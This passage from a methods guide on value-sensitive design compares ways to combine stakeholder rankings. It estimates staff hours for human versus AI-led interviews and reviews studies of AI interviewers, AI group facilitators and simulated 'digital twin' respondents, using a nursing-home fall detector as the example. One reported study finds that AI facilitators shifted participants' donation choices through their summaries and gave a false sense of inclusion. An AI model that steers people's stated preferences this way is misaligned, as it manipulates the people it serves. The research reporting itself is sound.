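In a chapter of Friedman and Hendry's book, Janet Davis compares CodeCOOP with BlueReach, another system for sharing knowledge at work. BlueReach's designers treated reputation mainly as an incentive, expecting people to share useful information because it would make them look good. Research showed that fear of looking bad was keeping people away, but only after a disappointing launch. CodeCOOP's designers had studied such fears before they built the system, and its launch succeeded.

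The comparison supports asking people early, but it provides little evidence about dams and flows in particular. The two systems differed in more than their design method, and one of CodeCOOP's designers co-wrote the book that reports its success.

### Choose a set of options

A team can sometimes choose several designs instead of one. Friedman and Hendry's book also describes a variation that Denning and colleagues developed for heart implants. The team starts with the design that offends the fewest people, then adds the one that appeals to the most people who don't yet have a design they like. It repeats this until everyone has a design they like or the set reaches a maximum size.

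In the nursing-home example, the team would start with the cord, which 20 people like. Suppose three of them also like the camera. Adding the camera then gives another 57 people a device they like, and if the remaining 23 all like the floor sensor, three kinds of device are enough for everyone.

This brings back the camera, which 12 people strongly object to. The camera may be acceptable if it is only in the rooms of residents who want it, but it would still film the nurses and visitors who come in. The night nurse would also have to learn three alarm systems. The method works best when one person's choice has little effect on anyone else.

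### Combine everyone's preferences into one ranking

Another approach is to calculate one ranking for the whole group from the rankings of its members. Suppose the same 100 people also rank the four devices:

| People | Their ranking |
|---|---|
| 60 | Camera, floor sensor, pendant, cord |
| 28 | Floor sensor, pendant, cord, camera |
| 12 | Cord, pendant, floor sensor, camera |

The Kemeny distance can measure how far a group ranking is from each person's own. The Dutch energy study used it to compare choices with reasons. Four devices make six pairs, and each reversed pair adds 2, so the maximum distance is 12.

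Roger Lera-Leri and colleagues developed a method that covers a whole family of rules. Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, describe how a single number, p, sets the ethical principle. Lera-Leri and colleagues apply it to numerical value preferences, but a simplified version for rankings chooses the group ranking *r* that minimises

Σ distance(r, person i)^p,

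where the sum runs over everyone in the group. With p = 1, this is the utilitarian rule, which minimises total distance. As p grows, large distances count for more. At infinity only the largest one matters, which gives the egalitarian rule and protects the worst-placed person. Here are the results for the 100 people:

| Rule | Group ranking | Distance for the 60 | For the 28 | For the 12 | Total |
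|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | Camera, floor sensor, pendant, cord | 0 | 6 | 12 | 312 |
| p = 2 | Floor sensor, then camera and pendant tied, then cord | 3 | 3 | 9 | 372 |
| p = infinity | Floor sensor, pendant, cord, camera | 6 | 0 | 6 | 432 |

With p = 1, the 60 people get the ranking they want, and the other 40 have no influence. The same would be true of any majority that agreed on a full ranking. With p at infinity, nobody is more than 6 away from the chosen ranking. No ranking could do better, because the 60 and the 12 have exactly opposite rankings, so ordering any pair the way one group wants goes against the other. Several rankings reach this limit, and the table shows the one with the lowest total.

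The egalitarian rule protects even a minority of one. If 11 of the 12 people adopted the majority's ranking, the result would stay the same, with the camera last. If the twelfth did so too, the camera would tie for second. One person's answer can therefore change the result, which is the sensitivity to misreporting that Liscio and colleagues warn about.

"Worst-placed" also has a narrow meaning here, because a ranking records that someone put a device third but not whether she could live with it. The egalitarian ranking puts the floor sensor first, although eight people strongly object to it. Dams and flows takes such objections into account, and at a threshold of 7% it would have removed the sensor.

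Lera-Leri and colleagues combine people's value preferences instead of their rankings of devices. A team that does the same gets a group ranking of privacy, safety and independence, but still has to judge how well each device serves each value. People may disagree about that too. Two residents who both put safety first may judge a pendant's safety differently because one always wears hers and the other leaves it on the sink.

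### Keep several rankings

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues propose a method that doesn't force everyone into one agreement. It represents each person by the weights she gives to a set of values and her judgement of how well each option serves them. She also has a tolerance, which limits how far an agreement may be from her own position. The method works like this:

1. It links people whose positions are closer than both of their tolerances allow.
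2. Each person's position moves a little towards those of the people she is linked to, while her original position pulls it back.
3. The method drops links between people who have moved too far apart and adds links between people who have moved close enough together.
4. It repeats these steps until the positions settle. Each connected group then has its own agreement.

The pull is stronger for values that a person cares about more. When an agreement moves away from her judgement of an option, the cost to her is

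((group's judgement − her judgement) / (1 − her weight for that value))².

In the researchers' example, two friends both rate a private car 3 out of 7 for safety, but one gives safety a weight of 0.6 and the other 0.3. If the group settles on a score of 5, the cost is 25 for the first friend and about 8 for the second.

The researchers tested the method on 876 participants in the Súdwest-Fryslân energy consultation. The number of groups depended heavily on the tolerance:

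| Tolerance | Number of groups |
|---|---|
| Lowest quarter of the distances between people | 45 |
| Median distance | 8 |
| Upper quarter | 3 |
| Largest distance | 1 |

The lowest tolerance produced one large group and many tiny ones, often of a single person. The median tolerance produced eight groups. Becoming the sustainable energy provider for the Netherlands was the top policy for one of them and the bottom policy for another, a difference that a single ranking would have hidden.

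The agreements fit individuals better than a single agreement for everyone did, but this is partly a result of the grouping itself, since an agreement for a smaller group can stay closer to its members. The researchers also gave every participant the same tolerance for compromise without asking how far each would go, so the number of groups reflects that choice as well as the disagreements in the municipality.

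Two measures from *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) can help a team decide how many groups to keep. The researchers developed them for software that learns people's value preferences from comparisons between courses of action, and tested the software on simulated societies. Representativeness is the average share of a person's preferences that match their group's ranking. Conciseness is the difference between the two most similar groups. If it is low, the team may be able to merge those groups without losing much.

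Across the six pairs of devices, a single ranking that follows the majority has a representativeness of 0.74. Keeping all three groups raises it to 1. If the team keeps the majority's ranking and merges the 12 people into the group of 28, using the 28's ranking for both, representativeness is 0.94. The average stays high because the 12 are so few, but the merged group's ranking is wrong on half of the pairs for each of them. The team should report the figure for each group separately, especially when the smallest group objects most.

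Keeping several rankings is most useful when the home can act on them. The home can put a cord in one bedroom and a floor sensor in the next, but everyone shares the corridor, so the team still has to choose one device there and explain the choice to the people who ranked it last.

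## Run the study with more people: what human moderation costs and what can replace it

A company that runs forty nursing homes shouldn't choose a fall detector for all of them after interviewing a dozen people in one. But interviewing every resident, relative and nurse would take far more interviewers than the company employs. Liscio and colleagues see this difficulty in scaling up as a general weakness of VSD. They agree that photographs and videos tie value estimation to a design context, but argue that "the need for human moderation limits the scale" of such methods.

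They give no figure for how much time moderation takes or how large a study can get before it becomes impractical. The claim is also too broad, because researchers have shown people concrete situations without a moderator. Munson and colleagues posted screenshots of public-records websites to 1,000 households. Only 134 replied, so people's willingness to answer limited that study. In the plaza study, 750 passers-by filled in a survey about a real camera. A team needs a moderator when someone has to ask follow-up questions or manage a group.

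### What moderators do

An interviewer explains the task, notices when an answer is vague and asks why. She does this with one person at a time, so her work grows with the number of interviews.

Participants in an online discussion also talk to each other, so a moderator removes abuse, keeps the discussion on the subject and tries to draw in people who have said nothing. The workload depends on how much people write and how badly they disagree, so 50 angry participants may need more moderation than 1,000 polite ones. Liscio and colleagues say that discussion on unmoderated platforms is often poor because it polarises and leaves people out. They say that human moderators with AI support improve it, but that many moderators are needed.

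*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) uses "heavy human moderation" in yet another sense, to describe methods that need people to score how well every possible decision serves every value. Each person would give 12 scores for four fall detectors and three values, and 250 for 50 train routes and five values. Participants do this scoring themselves, so hiring more interviewers wouldn't reduce the work. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues instead ask people to compare options in pairs.

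### An estimate of staff hours

The hours below are assumptions for a 45-minute interview with photographs and a short questionnaire with one written comment. A team should replace them with its own figures after a pilot.

| Task | Hours per interview | Hours per questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting and scheduling | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Explaining the study and getting consent | 0.25 | 0 |
| Asking questions and following up | 0.75 | 0 |
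| Checking the transcript | 0.5 | 0 |
| Coding | 2.0 (two people) | 0.1 |
| Total | 4.0 | 0.15 |

Some work, such as writing and piloting the questions, takes the same time however many people take part. The estimate includes 40 hours of this work for the questionnaire and 80 for the interviews, which also need a coding manual. Testing an AI interviewer adds 40 hours, and testing automated coding adds another 40.

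An AI interview needs no appointment and participants can read the explanation themselves, so recruiting, checking and coding take 2.6 hours per person. If software also does the coding, and people check and recode 10% of the transcripts, the figure falls to 0.35 hours. These are the total staff hours:

| Design | 10 participants | 100 participants | 1,000 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire only | 42 | 55 | 190 |
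| Human interviews, human coding | 120 | 480 | 4,080 |
| AI interviews, human coding | 146 | 380 | 2,720 |
| AI interviews, automated coding with checks | 164 | 195 | 510 |

A thousand human interviews would take one person about two and a half years of full-time work, so Liscio and colleagues are right about studies of that size. But the conversations account for less than a fifth of that time. Replacing only the interviewer would save 1,360 hours and leave 2,720, most of them spent on coding. A team could save 800 hours without any AI by having the second coder read only a fifth of the transcripts.

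With ten participants, automation takes more time than it saves. On these assumptions, AI interviews with human coding start to save time at about 29 participants.

Group sessions take less staff time per person. If two staff members spend two hours with eight people, each participant takes half an hour of staff time. But a thousand participants would need 125 sessions, and the company would have to find moderators who can stop a manager from dominating a resident, and do so in much the same way each time.

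### Recording moments by phone

Pommeranz and colleagues, who compared a questionnaire with photo interviews, designed a phone app that could do part of an interviewer's work. The user photographs a situation that matters to her and tags it with value words. She records how she feels and whether she thinks the situation is good or bad, right or wrong, beneficial or harmful, and she can add a reason. Later she looks through her entries on a website, chooses which to share, and discusses those with the designer.

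This would let a team learn about moments when no interviewer could be present, such as a resident's early-morning trip to the bathroom. It would also give the participant more to do. In the first Android version, she had to notice the important moments herself. The researchers wanted later versions to detect some of them, for instance from her location or a long phone call.

Prompts at set times are another solution, but they interrupt people and bore them by repeating the same questions. Pommeranz and colleagues cite a field study in which showing people charts of their own data raised compliance by 23%.

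They had not tested a finished version with users when they described the design. They developed it for direct stakeholders, since people who will never use a product have less reason to keep recording. A study of the fall detector could therefore leave out the daughter and the visitor. The interviews in their comparison were useful partly because several people had trouble finding a value word for a picture.

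### Classifying values in text

Automated coding replaces the most expensive task in the estimate. An older approach is to list words typical of each value and have a program count them. This approach would miss "it can't see me", which is about privacy but contains no obvious privacy word.

Researchers can also train a language model on remarks that people have already labelled, as Liscio and colleagues did with the 3,229 explanations from the Dutch energy consultation. Their model needed about 30% of these for training, so people would have had to label roughly 1,000 explanations before the model could label the rest. This would greatly reduce the labelling work in a national consultation but would not reduce it at all in a study with 30 interviews.

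Current language models can classify text from written instructions, so a team can give them the same coding manual it gives to people. The team still needs remarks coded by hand to measure how often the models are wrong, and the errors matter more for some purposes than for others.

In an invented set of 1,000 remarks, software labels 300 as being about privacy. People check the labels and find that 30 of the 300 are wrong and that the software missed 35 other remarks about privacy. The true count is 305, so the software's total is almost right even though 65 remarks are labeled wrongly. A company could use the total to estimate how common the concern is, but a nurse choosing a device for one resident should read what that resident said, because the label on any one remark may be wrong.

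Rare values are harder to label accurately with software. If ten of the 1,000 remarks are about dignity, and the software finds all ten but also wrongly labels 2% of the rest, about 20 of the 30 remarks under "dignity" will be mistakes. A person should check those 30, which takes only a few minutes.

### AI interviewers

In an AI interview, a language model reads each answer and writes the next question. *Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026) compared this with human interviewing in a randomized experiment with 41 university students. The students typed answers to questions about times they had needed help with their studies. Twenty had an AI interviewer, and the other 21 had one of two human interviewers with some training. All the students knew whether their interviewer was an AI or a person.

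The median interview lasted between 28 and 29 minutes in both groups. The AI interviewer asked 31 questions on average and the human interviewers asked 14, largely because the software took 3 seconds to produce a question and the people took 39. Students wrote 65% more in total to the AI interviewer, though each answer tended to be shorter. Nearly all the answers were on topic. On a scale from 1 to 5, coders rated the answers' specificity at 3.6 on average in the AI interviews and 3.8 in the human ones. This difference could be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out a human advantage of up to 0.7 points.

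The software also failed in ways that a person wouldn't. On the first day it repeated questions, and in one interview it produced long off-topic passages. The researchers discarded all four AI interviews from that day and revised the system. Later, five of the 20 students with an AI interviewer skipped a total of 22 questions, while nobody with a human interviewer skipped any. Guven and colleagues suggest that the follow-up questions may have become repetitive, or that refusing a machine may feel less rude. If refusing does feel less rude, that could be an advantage in a nursing home, because a resident who would give a person a polite but false answer might skip the question instead.

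The model was small and based on one from 2023, so current models should do better. Because it ran on the researchers' own server, no outside company received the answers. A nursing home could do the same to protect what residents say about their health. *AInterviewer* (2026) describes a pilot with 40 participants and similar results, but this seems to be an earlier analysis of the same experiment.

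Guven and colleagues don't claim that AI can replace expert interviewers. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, provide a comparison with professionals. They interviewed American homeowners about replacing windows and doors. Some participants spoke with an AI interviewer, some recorded answers to fixed questions without any follow-up, and some spoke with a professional:

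| | AI interviewer | Fixed questions | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 139 | 154 | 24 |
| Average time the participant spoke (minutes) | 8.1 | 4.3 | 11.3 |
| Average number of words | 952 | 609 | 1,404 |
| Cost per interview | $33 | $33 | $163 |
| Different needs found in 24 interviews | 112 | 76 | 109 |
| Different needs found in all interviews | 238 | 188 | 109 |

The follow-up questions clearly helped, since 24 AI interviews revealed about as many customer needs as 24 interviews by professionals, and many more than the fixed questions did. The AI interviews also covered more themes than the professional ones in three of the four interview sections. At that sample size, each need cost about $7 to find with the AI interviewer and $36 with a professional.

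The professionals completed only 24 of the 30 planned interviews because so many people didn't show up. Completion was less of a problem with the AI interviewer, where the researchers had to exclude five people for incomplete answers.

The counts of needs are imprecise. A language model extracted the needs and other software grouped similar ones, but some of the 252 needs on the full list are the same need in different words. For example, four of the ten most common are about affordable or cost-effective replacements. People who talk more will probably produce more of these duplicates. The researchers also recruited the professionals' participants separately, so the comparison with that group was not randomized.

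The part of the interview most relevant to estimating values is probably the one about how people use their windows and doors and how they feel about them. In that part, participants gave the professionals deeper answers and said about four times as much as they did to the AI interviewer. But the platform allowed the AI interviewer only three turns there, so a less restricted one might have done better.

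Participants also sounded more positive, energetic and assertive when they spoke to a person. The AI interviewer worked only from a transcript, so it could not hear tone of voice. If a resident pauses for a long time before saying "I suppose it's fine", a good interviewer will ask about the pause, but software that receives only the words may move on to the next question.

*Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, recommends them when human interviewers are unavailable, when a sensitive topic might lead people to give a human interviewer socially acceptable answers, and when emotion and complex follow-up questions aren't central. The 2026 results suggest that the advice about follow-up questions is already too cautious, though the advice about emotion still seems right.

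### Eighty thousand interviews in a week

*What 81,000 people want from AI*, published by Anthropic in March 2026, describes what is probably the largest AI-led interview project. Anthropic invited everyone with an account for Claude, its AI model, to talk to an interviewer based on Claude. In one week in December 2025, 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. The interviewer asked a fixed list of questions and followed up based on each person's answers.

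Human interviewers have worked on nearly this scale. Anthropic names two earlier projects with about 60,000 participants each, the World Bank's "Voices of the Poor" and a University of Southern California archive of testimonies about genocide. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* puts the archive at 52,000 to 59,000. Human moderation therefore sets no fixed limit on a study's size, but it makes large studies slow and expensive, and few design projects have a budget like the World Bank's.

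The project also shows that software can keep asking "why", as VSD interviews require. Many people first said they wanted to be more productive. When the AI interviewer asked what that would make possible, some talked about their families instead. One office worker in Colombia said being more efficient had given them time to cook with their mother. A questionnaire that asked people to rate productivity would have missed this.

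According to Anthropic, researchers still set the goals of a study, revise the interview guide that Claude drafts, and check and interpret the findings. Claude assigned each person's main wish to a single category. The largest was "professional excellence", with 18.8%, while 11.1% fell under "time freedom". Someone who wants to work faster to get home earlier could belong in either, so the ranking depends partly on how Claude classified such answers.

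With 80,508 participants, random sampling error on a figure like 18.8% is only about 0.3 percentage points. But interviewing more people in the same way would not correct any bias from including only active Claude users who chose to take part, or from asking about their hopes before their concerns.

### AI facilitators

Groups are harder to moderate than individuals, and the evidence for AI moderators is weaker. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) put 1,475 people into 281 online groups. Each group had ten minutes to choose one of three invented cities to host a sporting event. Each member knew only some of the facts. Those facts favoured one city, but the full set favoured another, so members had to share what they knew to find the best choice.

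Some groups had no facilitator, some saw a message encouraging them to share, some had a human facilitator, and some had GPT-4o, an AI model from 2024. Groups with the AI facilitator mentioned about three more of the 30 facts than groups with no facilitator, and two and a half more than groups with a human. Every member contributed something new in 61% of the AI-facilitated groups, 47% of the human-facilitated groups and 39% of the groups with no facilitator. The AI facilitator was much more likely to address people individually than the human facilitators were, which may explain the difference.

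However, the AI-facilitated groups did not make better decisions. They chose the best city 23% of the time, compared with 30% for groups with a human facilitator and 31% for groups with no facilitator, and these differences could be due to chance. The human facilitators were ordinary participants with brief instructions, so the study can't show whether professionals, who typically charge $1,500 to $3,000 a day, would have done better.

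Getting quiet people to speak in a design session is valuable even if the final decision doesn't improve, because a team that wants to identify values needs to hear from everyone. But a facilitator can also change what people say they want. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in two experiments with 879 people, reported in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*. Groups of three discussed for five minutes how to divide real donations among three charities, and each person then proposed a split.

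AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, which was already high, but they shifted some of the money. In the second experiment, one version lowered the average share for the Global Fund for Women by 5.5 percentage points compared with groups that had no facilitator. The facilitators appear, from the transcripts, to have made unusual proposals seem more important by repeating them when they summed up the discussion. Parisi and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance. They also had no human facilitators for comparison, and a person who sums up a discussion may well have the same effect.

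Participants preferred having an AI facilitator, often because they felt it included everyone. But messages were as unevenly distributed among participants as before, and people wrote slightly fewer of them. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". A nursing home that asked residents if they had felt included would get a reassuring answer even if they hadn't spoken more. It would do better to track how much each resident spoke and whose suggestions made it into the design.

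A safer use of AI would be to send private notes to a human facilitator, for example that two residents haven't spoken for ten minutes. The facilitator could then invite them to speak, and no software would summarize anyone's opinion.

### Simulated respondents

Some companies also offer to replace the participants. They give a language model information about a person and ask it to answer as that person would. Marketers call the result a digital twin. A twin saves recruiting and interviewing time, but replacing a stakeholder requires a different test from replacing a moderator.

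Deng and colleagues built a simulated twin of each participant in their AI and fixed-question interviews, then compared the twin's reactions to advertisements with the participant's. On five-point rating scales, the twins based on AI interviews were off by an average of 1.03 points. Twins built only from screening answers and demographic facts, such as income and education, were off by 1.08. The extra conversation in the AI interviews did not make the twins more accurate than the fixed questions did.

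Participants also ranked three claims about the company's products and three about a particular window. Twins based on AI interviews ordered about 67% of the pairs of claims correctly, compared with 66% for twins based only on demographic facts and 50% for guessing.

The twins did worse when a question was far from anything in the interview, and when their reasoning differed from the person's. People tended to react quickly and intuitively, while the twins' reasoning was more deliberate. Giving a twin the person's response to one similar advertisement made its predicted ratings more accurate.

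Other results are mixed. Deng and colleagues describe a project in which twins based on two-hour interviews with more than 1,000 Americans predicted survey answers better than demographic facts did, but they point out that the interviews and the survey covered many of the same subjects. They also cite a set of 19 studies in which extensive survey data gave twins no advantage over demographic facts.

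Simulated groups seem to be even less reliable. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) cites several studies in which groups of language models behaved differently from groups of people and failed to reproduce how conflicts develop. This is a serious weakness because design sessions are often most informative when people disagree.

A simulated daughter might well mention guilt about the fall detector's screen, because people have written about such feelings. The team would learn that guilt is possible, which helps when listing values, but not whether any daughter of a resident in this home feels guilty, or how much privacy her mother would give up to spare her that guilt. Simulated respondents are therefore best for testing an interview guide before real people see it.

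### Validity and legitimacy

If a company can hold 1,000 interviews for about $33 each, it has to worry less about moderation than about whether it interprets the answers correctly and whether the people affected have reason to accept the process.

Many nursing-home residents can't easily use an AI interviewer because they are hard of hearing or have dementia, and some would refuse to talk to a machine. If the company interviews only the others, it will hear mostly from healthier residents, who may be less likely to need a fall detector. Interviewing more people this way would make the results look more certain without correcting that bias.

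Liscio and colleagues argue that people must consent to having their values inferred and be able to dispute the result. A resident who agrees to chat about her room hasn't necessarily agreed to let software rank her values and use the ranking to choose a sensor. At a minimum, the company should show her the estimate and tell her whom to contact if it is wrong, so a study with 1,000 participants needs someone to answer those messages.

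Who runs the study also matters. In separate research, Anthropic found that only 15% of Americans trust AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. Its interview project was open about its methods, but Anthropic chose the questions, supplied the interviewer and sorted the answers. A nursing-home company that interviews its own residents has a similar conflict of interest, because it may prefer the detector that lets it employ fewer night nurses. Asking residents' councils to approve the questions and see the results would help more than adding participants.

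The cost of human moderation still matters for small organisations and for group sessions, where no AI facilitator has yet proved a good substitute for a skilled person. But for individual interviews, the claim about moderation and scale is much weaker now than it was in 2023.

### When a small study is enough

A team that only wants to discover which values are at stake may not need scale at all. If a share *p* of people would raise a concern in an interview, the chance of hearing it at least once in *n* randomly chosen interviews is

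1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Share who would raise it | 10 interviews | 24 interviews | 100 interviews | 1,000 interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 92% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 5% | 40% | 71% | 99% | over 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 21% | 63% | over 99% |

Two dozen interviews will probably reveal a concern that one person in ten would mention, but they will probably miss one that only one in a hundred would. Choosing participants carefully is often a cheaper way to find the rarer concern than interviewing more people. If the two night nurses are 2% of the people in a home, interviewing both is much better than interviewing 100 people at random.

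In the heart implant study, one patient was enough to reveal that a tattooed password could remind people of concentration camps. Interviewing 1,000 patients would have shown how many felt the same way, but the designers already had a good reason to look for an alternative.

In a small study, the same interviewer can also return a week later, notice that someone is upset, or spend an hour on a subject nobody expected. But small studies can't provide reliable percentages. If half the participants in 24 interviews mention a concern, the margin of error for that estimate is about 20 percentage points. A team that plans to remove any option to which 7% of people strongly object needs far more participants, though it can reach them with a questionnaire, without any interviews.

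### Dividing the work

Suppose the company with forty homes wants to hear from 1,000 residents, relatives and staff. It could divide the work like this, with hours based on the earlier estimate:

| Step | Who does it | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|
| 25 interviews with photographs, to find the values and write the coding manual | People | 180 |
| 300 shorter interviews using the same photographs | AI interviewer and automated coding, with people recoding 10% | 185 |
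| 30 more interviews, for comparison | People | 120 |
| A questionnaire for all 1,000, with ratings of each device | Software, with people reading the comments | 190 |
| Four design sessions | People | 32 |
| Total | | 707 |

This is about a sixth of the time 1,000 human interviews would take. The first 25 participants should include every group in the stakeholder analysis, with extra places for small groups such as night nurses and for residents who can't use the AI interviewer.

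The company should choose the 30 people for the comparison at random from those who agreed to either kind of interview. If 40% of them mention being a burden on their families to a human interviewer, but only 15% of the people with an AI interviewer do, the AI interviews are probably missing something. Thirty interviews can reveal only large differences like this one.

The AI interviewer should ask the main questions exactly as the team wrote them and add no more than two or three follow-ups to each. Guven and colleagues restricted their AI interviewer to follow-ups on fixed main questions, which kept the interview close to questions the researchers could justify. Participants should be able to skip any question or ask to speak with a person instead.

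The table leaves out the task of checking answers for urgent problems, which the company can't postpone until the analysis. If a resident tells the AI interviewer that she fell last night and nobody came, a member of staff has to read it that day.
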